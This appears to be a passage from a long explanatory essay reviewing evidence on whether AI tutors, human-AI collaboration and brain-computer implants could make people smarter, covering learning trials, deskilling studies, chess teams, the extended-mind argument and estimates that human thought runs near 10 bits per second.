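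Goblins, a maths program that lets pupils talk to a cartoon version of their teacher, did better at getting pupils to use it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of 6,000 pupils in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with it, and that this half scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. But pupils were not randomly assigned to use it, and keener pupils may have practised more.

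The Maryland result is more worrying. Students whose course included the tutor participated much less in the course's online activities, by 0.9 SDs, so the tutor may have replaced useful work. When Liu and colleagues included courses without a matching section, the estimated loss fell to 0.29 SDs and was not quite significant by the usual standard. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could have affected the result. But Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, also found a gap between assisted and independent work. Among 148 students on a mathematics course, those who got an AI tutor earlier did better on their homework but not in their exams.

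The British trial avoided the engagement problem by opening a chat whenever a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding. A human tutor checked each of the model's messages before the pupil saw it and approved about three-quarters with few or no changes, so the trial is better evidence for AI working with a human tutor than for AI alone. According to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), pupils with either kind of live tutoring corrected their mistakes over 90 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent with a ready-made hint.

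Low engagement would matter less in an intelligence explosion, because that would depend on how much highly motivated adults can learn. The Harvard trial is closer to that case, and it had the best result of the six. In Sierra Leone, too, the strongest pupils gained the most. A good AI tutor might therefore help future researchers much more than the average school trial suggests, though a test at the end of a physics lesson is weak evidence of how well they would do research years later.

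### Does the pupil get better at building tutors?

None of these trials showed a rise in general intelligence. They mostly tested the subject or task that people had just studied, so a gain of 0.26 SDs in maths should not be read as a gain of 4 IQ points. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on language-model tutors and found little evidence about whether lessons last or carry over to new tasks. Oreopoulos and Low also ran a smaller experiment in which an AI tutor helped pupils get the next question right, but the benefit on a test a week later was small and uncertain. A larger British trial, registered as *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, may provide better evidence. It is planned to include 1,200 pupils, last a full school term and use an independent maths test.

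An AI tutor could still contribute to an intelligence explosion without raising general intelligence, if it made people better at building the next tutor. The British trial came closest to this, because several of its human tutors said in interviews that they had picked up new teaching methods from the model. If they then taught better without it, and engineers trained the next model on their improved lessons, people and machine could keep improving each other. But the trial didn't test whether the tutors had become better teachers.

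The example of Go suggests that people who learn from a machine may not be able to do much to improve it. Professional Go players improved a great deal after 2016, but AlphaZero learned without human games, so even a much better human player would have had nothing to add to its training. Go software improved because engineers improved machine learning. Tutors built on language models depend on the same kind of progress, so a programme that relied on them would speed up human learning mainly by speeding up AI.

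It is also unclear who could teach research on improving minds. AlphaZero could teach grandmasters because it was better at chess than they were. A machine that was better than every scientist at this research could presumably do it itself, and might find machine minds easier to improve than human ones. But a teacher doesn't always have to outperform the pupil. Athletics coaches rarely run as fast as their athletes, and a tutor might notice that a scientist always gives up too early on a certain kind of problem, even if the tutor couldn't solve it either.

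Faster teaching would help, but only up to a point. Suppose a scientist starts training at 20, needs eight years to reach the frontier of her field, and retires at 65. She has 37 years for research. A tutor that halved her training time would give her 41 years, or 11 per cent more, and one that taught her everything instantly would give her 45, or 22 per cent more. Any larger gain would have to come from making her a better scientist.

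## Does working with AI improve the person or only the result?

People use tutoring programs to learn, but most people who use AI at work want to finish a task, and anything they learn is a by-product. After a year of working with a language model, a translator might translate better even when she works without it. Or her translations might be better only when she uses the model. She might also get worse at translating alone, because the model now does the parts of the job that kept her in practice.

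Researchers couldn't tell from the quality of a translator's work during a year of using an AI model how her own skill had changed. They would have to test her without the model beforehand, measure her work while she uses it, and test her without it again at the end. They would also need a similar translator who never uses it to compare her with. If both score 60 at first, and a year later the AI user scores 65 and her colleague 70, the AI user has lost no skill but has learned less than she might have.

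Such tests are rare. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data companies collect on AI use show people applying skills they already have, but give little evidence of whether anyone is forming new ones. Surveys have a similar limit. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do, and 36.9 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach. They may well be right, but their answers don't show how much of that work they could now do without AI.

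Psychologists call handing part of a mental task to an external aid cognitive offloading. People offload memory to a shopping list and arithmetic to a calculator. Offloading usually improves the result, but people may do worse when they lose the aid. They can also offload reasoning to a language model, including reasoning that a learner needs to practise.

### Learners who lose their assistant

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot and another with a version that gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbooks and notes. Then everyone took an exam without AI.

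| Group | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The pupils with the tutoring version more than doubled their practice scores, then did about as well in the exam as pupils who had used a textbook. Gao (2025), in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, notes that the tutoring version had the correct solutions to every practice problem, while the plain chatbot got about half of them wrong, so the difference in practice scores may have little to do with teaching. The chatbot's mistakes lowered pupils' practice scores but not their exam scores, apparently because pupils copied its answers without absorbing the errors.

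Adults can show a similar loss after about ten minutes of AI help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments. Some participants had GPT-5 in a side panel, where they could type "answer?" and get the solution. The panel then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer or a skipped problem.

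| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could easily pass that check with GPT-5's help. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 who had it. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

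How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers. This group later solved 65 per cent of the problems without the AI. People who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may simply have cared less.

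The final test came immediately, so the loss might have worn off by the next day. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by André Barcaui that found lasting harm to the performance of undergraduates who had used AI for coursework, so at least some of these effects may last.

Professionals learning a new tool have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while those without averaged 67 per cent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. Since everyone was new to Trio, the gap reflects skill that people failed to gain, not skill they lost. It was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that people especially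 need if they hand their programming to an AI.

InfoQ (2026) reports on a study in which programmers who asked an AI assistant conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more on a test, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. These figures are rough because each group was small. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, also questions whether the study deserves its reputation as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The test covered knowledge of one library after one session, and a programmer might sensibly decide that she didn't need to remember that library.

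### Can the same tools make people better?

Asking AI for explanations seems to do little harm, but that doesn't mean it improves people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* offers some evidence of improvement among very able people. The 2026 study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs in their practice records that AI was doing some of the work. Ordinary users with stronger signs of this tended to improve more slowly, but the pattern didn't appear among users linked to two elite competitions, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards AI tended to outperform the others when working without it.

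The contests admit only people who can program without help, so anyone who had let AI replace their practice would probably not have qualified. The study gives this selection as a likely explanation, so the results don't show that talented people benefit from AI and everyone else suffers. But they suggest that some people use AI heavily and still become excellent, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion led by a small group of researchers.

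Making AI help more convenient may hinder learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. When help was easier to get, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse on the final solo puzzles.

### Brain recordings and essays

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write short essays, with one group using ChatGPT, another using a search engine and a third having no help. They recorded the writers' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated in the ChatGPT users. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from what they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in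 each of the other groups.

The study didn't show that AI damages the brain, though it became famous as evidence for that claim. A person who lets ChatGPT write her essay has less to think about, so lower coordination during the task is unsurprising. The more important test was a fourth session, in which people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. Their brain activity was less coordinated than that of people who had written unaided from the start, but only 18 people came back for this session, nine of them from the ChatGPT group. The unaided writers had also already practised writing alone for three sessions. In a published comment, Milan Stanković and colleagues criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reporting. People's failure to remember their own essays is probably the more useful finding, since it doesn't depend on interpreting an EEG.

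### Doctors before, during and after AI

Experienced professionals could lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the next three months, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI.

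If AI caused the drop, it is a serious loss. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent, so the drop is almost as large as the gain doctors typically get from using AI. But the patients in the two periods differed slightly, and Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against assuming that AI alone was responsible.

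A Norwegian trial followed the before, during and after design more closely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 13 doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
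| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors did better with AI. Most of the lasting gain that the 36.3 per cent suggests disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctors had done the examinations. The three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which pushed up the group's average. With so few examinations from them, the trial could also have missed a modest gain or loss. By then the less experienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice, and might have been expected to improve anyway.

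The Norwegian and Polish results don't necessarily conflict. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may look less carefully during a period of AI use and recover afterwards. AI may also help during training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who learned with AI, but it compared only six people.

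### Why learn what a machine can already do?

A student who lets AI do her homework may be making a reasonable choice. Gao models it with a set of problems that run from easy to hard. The AI can attempt the easier ones, up to a level d, and gets a share r of those right. The student decides what share of all the problems, a, she will learn to solve by herself. Together they solve:

- (1 − r)a + rd, if she stays below the AI's level
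- a, if she goes beyond it

Below the AI's level, a person's knowledge is useful only when the AI makes a mistake. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, learning to solve ten more problems at that level adds only one to the total the two can solve together, while learning to solve ten beyond the AI's level adds all ten. Gao therefore predicts that people will either stop well short of the AI's level or go well past it.

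Gao doesn't specify how much effort learning takes. For illustration, suppose that the effort is a²/2t, where t is higher for people who learn easily, and that the AI can attempt the easier half of the problems.

| Situation | Fast learner (t = 0.8): solves alone | Fast learner: solves with AI | Slower learner (t = 0.6): solves alone | Slower learner: solves with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | – | 60% | – |
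| AI right half the time | 80% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| AI right 90% of the time | 8% | 46% | 6% | 46% |

When the AI becomes more accurate, the fast learner gives up most of her learning, and she and the AI together solve fewer problems than she used to solve alone. She prefers this because it saves so much effort. The size of the drop comes from the assumed formula for effort, but Gao shows more generally that better AI needn't raise the number of problems that people and machines can solve together.

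The result could reverse if AI also makes learning much easier, especially in difficult subjects, because more people would then find it worthwhile to learn beyond what AI can do. People who want to improve their own minds also value learning for its own sake, which the model leaves out. Even so, the incentive to learn weakens as AI gets better, and people in a programme of human improvement would have to keep learning things they could get from a machine with almost no effort.

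### Do people and AI do better together?

Even if AI leaves people no smarter, a person and an AI working together might be far more capable than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

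Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who were good at the task seemed to know when to trust the AI, while weaker ones overruled it when it was right.

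These experiments mostly predate today's language models, but some newer ones show the same problem. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used their usual methods. The people consulting the models often left out important details or didn't take up the right suggestion. Better ways of working together could recover much of that loss, but the best result would still be close to what the AI can do alone.

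### What happened to human–computer chess teams

Chess players began working with computers earlier than people in most fields. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month before, but the match with computers ended 3–3 because they removed much of his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a machine could matter more than either a strong player or a strong machine.

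Vinge had proposed this kind of contest in 1993, and for some years the results seemed to support his hopes for human–machine teams. One Percent Rule's *Intelligence Augmentation*, a 2026 blog post, still uses the example of a grandmaster and an AI playing better together than either could alone. That was true of the early teams, but programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

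As a chess program improves, its human partner contributes less, even if her own chess hasn't got worse. Suppose the program chooses badly in 10 positions out of 100. She corrects 5 of those mistakes but wrongly overrules 3 good moves, so the team makes 2 fewer mistakes than the program would alone. If a better program chooses badly in only 1 position out of 100, she can correct at most 1 mistake. If she still overrules 3 good moves, the team makes at least 2 more mistakes than the program would alone.

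Other fields may not go the way of chess, which has a fixed goal. A scientist also has to decide what is worth finding out. But where people and machines have the same goal, a team of the two may keep its advantage only while the person can spot enough of the machine's mistakes.

### Is a reliable tool part of the mind?

All these tests assume that a person's mind is entirely inside her head. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers reject this assumption in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because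 the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

A tool has to meet some conditions to count as part of a person's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. He also wrote down its contents because he had accepted them as true, though Clark and Chalmers aren't sure this last condition is necessary.

On this view, the fact that a person does worse after losing the tool is no objection to augmentation. Inga would also do worse if a surgeon removed part of her brain, but nobody would conclude that her memory had never been hers. Similarly, a programmer who always has an AI assistant might reasonably care about what she can do with it and not about her score on a quiz without it.

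Today's AI systems only partly meet the conditions. A company can change or withdraw a language model overnight, and nobody should trust one without checking. The user has never accepted most of what the model contains. If checking requires a skill she has stopped practising, her performance with the model eventually suffers too.

Even if the tool is perfectly reliable and really is part of her mind, we can still ask which part is improving. If Otto's notebook started choosing the museum, planning the day and forming opinions about the paintings, Otto and his notebook might together become a brilliant art critic, but almost all of the criticism would come from the notebook. If engineers then improved the notebook every year while Otto stayed the same, it would be odd to call the result a human intelligence explosion.

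Researchers could test how much the person contributes by removing the person instead of the tool. If the output hardly fell, the tools must have been doing most of the thinking. As the tools do a growing share of the thinking, including the thinking that improves them, the process becomes an AI-led takeoff, even if a person is still involved. The machine parts would be just as fast and as hard to control if people called the whole system a human mind.

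### Designing AI as a thinking partner

*Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI "thought partners" that keep people involved in the thinking. A thought partner should understand the user's goals, knowledge and limitations, the user should be able to understand it, and both should share an accurate picture of the problem. Language models can imitate human conversation without reliably meeting any of these requirements. The paper therefore recommends giving machines explicit models of the user and the world, partly based on theories of how people reason with limited time, memory and attention. A programming partner might work out that a user has misunderstood how a function behaves, and explain the function before correcting her code.

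In a 2026 essay, the economist Unger and the computer scientist Narayanan argue that AI research focuses too much on replacing workers. Most AI agents take an instruction, work alone and return a finished product. Unger and Narayanan prefer "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can intervene at any point. They compare today's agents in many professions to an imaginary programming agent that produces only the ones and zeros a computer runs. Programmers can work with real coding agents because those agents write code that people can read and change. Lawyers and scientists often have nothing comparable, partly because there are few records of how experts in those fields reach their results.

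A partner like this might help people keep their skills, since they would still make many of the decisions. Participants who asked for hints or explanations did better, which also suggests this, but neither proposal reports a trial in which people worked with such a partner and then did better without it. A partner that involves its user also takes more of her time than an agent that finishes the job alone. If the agent's work is as good, employers will probably choose the agent. Liu and colleagues doubt that tutoring modes and limits on use will be enough while complete answers remain easy to get.

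Unger and Narayanan also want people to steer agents continuously while the agents work, which requires much faster responses. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would stop talking things through with them and start delegating. Faster agents would remove that delay, but the person would still have to read, think and type. Some people hope to speed up those steps with brain implants.

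## Would connecting brains to computers speed up thought?

Most of the brain implants now in trials are for people who can't move or speak. A surgeon places electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the hands or the mouth, where they pick up the voltage spike a neuron produces each time it fires. The user then attempts certain movements over and over while a computer records the spikes. A program called a decoder learns from these recordings which firing patterns go with which movements, then turns new patterns into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm. After a few minutes users stop thinking about their hands and the cursor goes where they want, according to *Neuralink*, a digest of announcements by Elon Musk's implant company on the French site Tesla Mag.

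Implants can also write signals to the brain, but only crudely, because the small current from an electrode makes a whole group of nearby neurons fire. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which artificial touch produced this way improved a person's control of a robotic arm. Artificial sight is harder. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, describes a device that can produce 100 tiny flashes of light. He concedes that a spoken description of the scene is probably more useful to a blind person, and since his company makes implants, he has no obvious reason to understate their value.

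### How fast are today's implants?

By October 2026 only about a hundred people had received a brain-computer implant in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). At least 21 of them have Neuralink's device, which has about a thousand electrodes, and others have devices from rivals such as Synchron, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience. In July a Neuralink video showed a participant driving an electric wheelchair (钛媒体, *420亿估值背后*, 2026). No regulator has approved Neuralink's device for general use. Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, but Infobae's October figure of 21 is the same one Neuralink reported in January.

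The table compares the speeds of some implants with ordinary typing and speech. The Neuralink figure was reported by the company and is the best any participant achieved. The other figures come from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024).

| Method | Words a minute | Share of a fast typist's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 133% |
| Fast typist | 120 | 100% |
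| Implant that decodes attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 52% |
| Neuralink, with letters assigned to imagined fingers (2026) | 40 | 33% |
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting (2021) | 18 | 15% |

Moran (2026) writes in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* that people now use speech implants at home, at speeds approaching natural conversation. That description seems generous for 62 words a minute, but it's a huge improvement for someone who couldn't communicate at all.

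Moving a cursor is the task in which implants come closest to normal performance. Researchers measure this in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Neuralink reports that able-bodied people with a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, and that several of its participants have reached that range. One passed 10 in his first week. But scores depend heavily on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only about 5 or 6 bits per second for an ordinary mouse.

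A high bit rate doesn't show that a device has more access to someone's thoughts. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) reports an average of about 8 bits per second, and nearly 10 for the best participant, using sensors on the scalp and no surgery. Participants looked at one of up to 200 targets on a screen, and software identified the target from the response in the visual parts of the brain, though a camera pointed at their eyes could also have shown where they were looking.

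### Reading blood flow with ultrasound

Merge Labs, backed by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised $252 million to develop an interface that uses ultrasound. The sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and show where blood is flowing faster, which usually means the neurons there are more active. Ultrasound could cover far more of the brain than electrodes can. The start-up Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain.

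*Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ultrasound can show details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but that the changes in blood flow it detects lag one or two seconds behind the neurons. If a device gets one useful reading in that time, matching a good mouse user's 10 bits per second would require each reading to identify one intention out of about a thousand for a one-second lag, or about a million for a two-second lag.

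Bone also distorts the sound. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) reports that Merge is leaning towards hardware under the skull, and that solid results are realistically more than a decade away. A rival, Bridge Neurotech, wants to avoid surgery altogether because, its founder told Infobae, nobody wants a hole in the head. Aleph has already produced a detailed image through an intact skull, but it shows blood vessels, not brain activity. Knutsson's *China’s ultrasound brain tech race heats up* explains that it is easier to stimulate the brain with ultrasound than to read signals from it. The Chinese company Gestala is starting with stimulation, as a treatment for chronic pain.

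### Musk's case for merging with AI

All these trials aim to restore lost abilities to a healthy level. Musk wants to go beyond that. He has said that the long-term purpose of Neuralink is to let people live in symbiosis with AI, and Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. Musk argues that people think much faster than they can express themselves. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. In his view, an implant would remove this bottleneck, and people could keep up with AI.

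But as Yudkowsky argued about Engelbart's text editor, writing faster helps little when most of the work is thinking. A novelist who writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day could type them in a little over eight minutes. If an implant put each word on the page the moment she chose it, she would save less than 2 per cent of her day. The saving would be larger for a programmer who gives an AI model instructions all day, or for anyone who types slowly. Musk's plan, though, could let people keep up with AI only if they already formed finished thoughts far faster than they can speak.

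### Where does the figure of 10 bits per second come from?

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think there is no such stream. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. To calculate this for a task, they count the different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the result. In typing, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't.

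A fast typist produces 2 words, or about 10 characters, per second. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit of new information, because readers can often guess the next letter, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. A character would carry 5 or 6 bits if every key on the keyboard were equally likely, but typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

Zheng and Meister used tasks with little movement to check whether slow muscles explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits per second.

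Zheng and Meister's estimates for different human activities range from about 5 to about 50 bits per second, partly because the methods differ. Speech comes to 13 bits per second using their calculation for typing, but a study of 17 languages that used a different calculation got 39. Their overall figure of 10 is therefore rough. The senses take in around a billion bits per second. A single colour-detecting cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has 6 million of them. People use perhaps one in every hundred million bits that arrive, and Zheng and Meister know of no good explanation for the gap.

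If thought runs at this speed, a faster connection would carry almost no extra information. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead of an implant. Even if thought ran at 50 bits per second, the top of their range, a perfect implant would be only five times as fast as typing. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says that neural engineering may never overcome this limit.

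Other evidence suggests the limit is in the brain. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how unpredictable images were and how briefly people saw them. They estimated from the number of mistakes that the mental process that selects what to attend to can handle only 3 or 4 bits per second. Because they measured accuracy rather than speed, slow finger movements are unlikely to explain this limit.

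### Do the critics leave room for faster thought?

Some critics think the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". The criticism doesn't help Musk much, because he wants to speed up conscious communication.

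Others doubt that the rate is fixed. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people who tracked a target by eye and hand processed more information per second when the task got harder. People may therefore work well below their limit on easy tasks. This is a reason not to treat an average from easy tasks as a maximum, though it isn't evidence that the limit is very high.

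Angle accepts that people make decisions at roughly 10 to 50 bits per second, and calculates that a 1959 telephone modem could transmit everything a person wants to do. But he argues that a device needs far more data than this to detect what the person has decided, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. He also points out that shooting a basketball involves much more than choosing a hoop, and that people want the experience as well as the result. These are both good reasons to build better implants for paralysed people, but neither is a reason to expect the implants to make anyone think faster.

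The most important gap in the evidence is that all of it comes from people using their ordinary senses and muscles. Jiang notes that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist without showing up in these tests, and that only experiments can settle the question. Even so, he expects diminishing returns from faster connections. A person's brain prepares many words that the person never says, so a decoder that reads more brain activity will pick up words the person would have rejected. The person has to recognise a sentence as their own and approve it before it counts as something they said, and this takes time. If the software skips that step, it will produce more words, but they may not be what the person meant.

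Bits also measure how much a person chooses, regardless of how good the choices are. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, a move carries at most 5 bits, whether a beginner or a grandmaster makes it. The grandmaster plays better because of how she chooses her move, and being able to report it twice as fast would not improve her chess. To make people more intelligent, an implant would have to improve how they choose.

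### Could an implant write knowledge into the brain?

Input might offer larger gains. At 10 bits per second, a person who learned day and night for a hundred years would take in about 4 gigabytes, less than an ordinary DVD holds. Copying even part of that directly into a brain would be a major advance.

Jiang argues that physical skills can't be written directly into a brain. A pianist's brain activity has been tuned to her own hands and muscles over years of correcting mistakes, so the same pattern would not fit anybody else. Stimulation might help a pupil learn faster, but she would still have to practise. He leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly. Even for these, an engineer would first have to know how the person's brain stores knowledge, because new ideas have to connect with old ones.

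### Connecting brains to brains

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes a similar obstacle to connecting brains to computers in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*: nobody knows how to write a program whose output would be useful to neurons. An implanted calculator could give its owner the answer to a sum, as a phone already does, but it's unclear what an implant should compute to help her have better ideas about philosophy.

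He is more hopeful about linking one piece of brain tissue to another, because neurons already organise themselves around signals from other neurons. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. He takes this as a sign that fast communication between distant regions is important for thinking, though the comparison is only suggestive, since human and rodent brains differ in many other ways. Electrodes could read signals in one region and send them to another along metal wires or optical fibres, which are faster than the brain's own wiring and take up less space. However, an adult brain might not learn to use the new connections.

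Benson-Tilsen puts current implants below 10<sup>4</sup> connections and guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than 10<sup>6</sup>. Reaching that from Neuralink's thousand or so would take about ten doublings. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, a problem he calls the "butcher number". If each of a million electrodes killed a hundred neurons, the brain would lose only a tenth of a per cent of its roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. But the damage would be concentrated in the regions surgeons had chosen for their importance to thinking. Electrodes also can't carry the signals that neurons send back across their natural connections, which may be important for learning.

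A link between two people's brains might need about a hundred times fewer connections, so it might be feasible soon. Benson-Tilsen hopes that two connected people would get some of the benefits of thinking with two brains, though he isn't sure they would be much better at hard philosophical problems. They can already talk to each other, and if conscious thought runs at 10 bits per second, exchanging sentences faster would help them little. To be much more useful than talking, the link would have to carry something they can't put into words, such as a half-formed hunch, in a form the other brain could use. He offers no experimental results for either kind of link.

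Mijail Serruya, who works on repairing damaged brains, is sceptical that connections are enough. In *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (2026), he compares extra recording channels to extra USB ports, which don't make a computer's processor any faster. The paper describes a surgeon who lost much of his language to a stroke. A speech implant can't help him because the tissue it would read from is gone. Serruya therefore wants to connect patients to an external system, made of electronics or living neurons, that does some of the missing computing.

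### What would count as enhancement?

Serruya proposes to work with people with epilepsy who already have electrodes in their brains so that doctors can find where their seizures begin, since few healthy people would volunteer for brain surgery. While a patient does everyday tasks, a device would either just pass signals from one part of her brain to another or also do some computing of its own. If passing the signals on is enough to restore an ability, she was missing connections, but if she improves only when the device also computes, she was missing processing.

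Researchers could adapt this design to test for enhancement. The patients would have to do better than they did before the operation on difficult problems unlike the ones they trained on, and be scored on the quality of their answers, not how quickly they moved a cursor. They would also have to beat similar people using the same software on an ordinary screen, since the benefit might otherwise come from the software and not from the connection to the brain. To rule out the effect of expectations, the device should send useless signals during some of each patient's tests, without the patient knowing which.

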